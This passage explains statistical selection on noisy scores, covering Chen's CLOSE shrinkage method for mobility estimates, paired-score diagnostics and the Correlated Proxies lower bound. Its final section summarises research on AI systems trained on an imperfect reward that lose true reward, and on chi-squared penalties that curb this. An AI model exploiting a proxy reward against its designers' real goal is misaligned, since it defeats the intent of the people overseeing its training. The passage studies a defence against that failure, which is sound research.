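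3. Use these estimates to calculate each candidate's expected true value, and rank by that.

If the shape is normal, the expected true value at score u is

(S²·m(S) + g(S)²·u) / (S² + g(S)²).

A noisy score thus moves towards the average for equally noisy candidates instead of the average for everyone. The more closely the standard error follows the true value V, the more the selector can learn from it. If the spread of the errors were exactly 10 per cent of V and the selector could see that spread, they could multiply it by ten to get V and would not need the score.

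Chen tested the method on 15 measures of economic mobility. In simulations modelled on the Atlas, CLOSE achieved over 90 per cent of the possible reduction in squared error. The standard method achieved 70 per cent on average, and as little as 40 per cent for some measures.

Chen also tested selection by picking the top third of tracts in each of the 20 largest US commuting zones. For 3 of the 15 measures, the standard method did worse than the raw estimates. At the median, CLOSE improved on the standard method by 3.2 times as much as the standard method improved on the raw estimates. For the average income rank of Black children, CLOSE's improvement over the standard method was about half a percentile, or roughly $500 a year in adult income.

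But CLOSE did very slightly worse than the standard method on the measure that a Seattle housing programme had used. The standard errors predicted little about that measure after adjustment for other tract characteristics. Keeping a third of the tracts is also mild selection. CLOSE assumes normal errors with known standard errors, and that assumption would matter more at stricter cutoffs.

### What repeated scores reveal

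Nobody knows the tracts' true mobility, so Chen estimated the gains by splitting each published estimate in two. With S known and W a fresh standard normal draw, the two versions are

U + √ω·S·W and U − S·W/√ω,

where the constant ω sets how the information is divided. If the original errors are normal, the errors of the two versions are independent. Chen picked tracts with the first version and judged the picks by the second.

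A selector who can score every candidate twice, independently, can measure directly whether a stricter cutoff helps. Let the scores be U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂, where V is the true value and the errors X₁ and X₂ are independent and average zero for any given candidate. Among the candidates picked by U₁, the average of U₂ is then an unbiased estimate of their mean true value, however the error spread varies with the true value. The errors need not be normal, and the selector need not know their standard errors.

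In the grant panel example, where worthless proposals had the wider errors, keeping the top 4.5 per cent gave a mean of 0.25, half the baseline. With 10,000 proposals, about 450 pass, and the average of their second scores has a standard error of about 0.09, small enough for the panel to notice the problem. With 1,000 proposals, the standard error is 0.28, and the panel would probably miss it.

With two scores per candidate, we can also estimate the spread of the errors. V cancels out of the difference U₁ − U₂, and half the squared difference is, on average, the error variance. Scores of 9 and 11 give 2, while scores of 90 and 110 give 200. If we group candidates by the mean of their two scores, the estimated variance is about the same in every group when noise is constant, and rises a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in value when noise is proportional. With normal errors, we can estimate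 a group's variance to within about 10 per cent from 200 pairs of scores.

This comparison can mislead because the mean of the two scores contains the same noise as their difference. Suppose every candidate is worth 10, and one score in ten is 20 points too high. (Subtracting 2 from every score would make the errors average zero without changing the result.) Most pairs are 10 and 10, with a mean of 10 and no difference, but pairs of 10 and 30 have a mean of 20 and a difference of 20. The spread therefore seems to rise with value, although every candidate is identical. Grouping candidates by a third independent score removes this artefact.

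A third score doesn't remove the effect of a hidden error spread that stays the same each time a candidate is scored. Suppose V is standard normal and, independently of V, half the candidates have S = 1 and half have S = 3. Half the squared difference between two scores then averages 3.7 among candidates whose mean score is near 0 and 8.7 among those whose mean is near 4, because candidates with wide errors get more extreme scores. Grouping candidates by a third score instead gives a similar pattern.

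However, wide errors produce extremely low scores as often as extremely high ones. Across all candidates, the covariance between the third score and half the squared difference of the other two equals the covariance between V and S². It is zero in this example, and positive if wide errors tend to go with high values. (This follows directly from the definitions, provided the errors are independent and average zero for each candidate.)

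Comparing repeated scores can't reveal an error that they share. If two reviewers believe the same false claim, both overrate the proposal, and their agreement makes the rating look reliable.

Paired scores also give very little information about the far tail of the error. An error of 1,000 points that affects one score in 10,000 adds about 100 to the variance of the error, but a sample of 1,000 pairs has an 82 per cent chance of not containing it. Even when 5,000 independent scores contain no gross error, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 6 in 10,000. A selector who keeps one candidate in 10,000 could then be picking only candidates whose scores contain gross errors.

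### A guarantee that needs only correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a lower limit on the gain from selection that doesn't require independent errors or light tails. They wrote it for AI systems trained on an imperfect reward, but it applies equally to picking candidates. It needs the correlation r between score and true value among all candidates, which must be positive, and a measure of how far selection changes the population, called the chi-squared divergence. If a selector keeps a fraction p of the candidates, this divergence is 1/p − 1. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

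gain in true value ≥ (1/r)·(gain in score − √((1 − r²)·(1/p − 1))).

To prove it, let A be the true value and B the score, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then B − rA has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Let L be 1/p for candidates that the selector keeps and 0 for the rest, so that the mean of any quantity among the survivors is its expected value after multiplying by L. For B − rA, that mean is

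E[(B − rA)·L] = E[(B − rA)·(L − 1)],

because subtracting 1 from L only subtracts E[B − rA], which is zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected product of two variables to the square root of the product of their mean squares. These are 1 − r² for B − rA and 1/p − 1 for L − 1. Among the survivors, the mean of B minus r times the mean of A is therefore at most √((1 − r²)·(1/p − 1)), and solving for the mean of A gives the result.

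The table applies the formula to a normally distributed score with a correlation of 0.9. The last column shows the gain if score and true value are jointly normal.

| Share kept | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true value | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 4% | 2.15 | 0.02 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | None | 2.40 |

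Keeping the top 10 per cent guarantees a gain of half a standard deviation, but keeping only the top 1 per cent can produce a loss. Suppose the scores are standard normal and every candidate's true value equals its score, except that the top 1 per cent of scorers are all worth −1.75. The correlation is still 0.90, but the average true value of the top 1 per cent is about 1.7 standard deviations below the baseline.

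With a normal score and a correlation below about 0.60, the formula does not guarantee a gain at any cutoff. Even with a correlation of 0.99, it guarantees a gain only when the cutoff is no stricter than about the top 0.2 per cent.

Scoring candidates twice can provide an estimate of r, the correlation between score and true value. If the two scores have equal variance and independent errors that average zero at every true value, they correlate at r², so an r of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between them. But rare errors can make this estimate wrong too. The counterfeits added to the lognormal example cut r from 0.52 to 0.19, but a sample of 5,000 candidates would probably contain none of them.

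Laidlaw and colleagues use the guarantee to justify penalising AI systems during training for diverging from a base policy, which is the behaviour that the system starts from or that designers had in mind. They measure divergence by comparing how often the trained system and the base policy reach each situation and take each action. In five simulated tasks, training on the imperfect reward alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while adding the chi-squared penalty gave a higher one. In a blood glucose management task, the true reward (in thousands) was −73 for the base policy, −599 for training without the penalty and −48 with it.

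For language models, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.9. The usual penalty, based on a different divergence, reached 16.8, a difference smaller than the variation between its own training runs. The comparison also used the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward, which a developer with only the proxy couldn't identify. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r. For any r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed tasks in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain cannot exceed zero.
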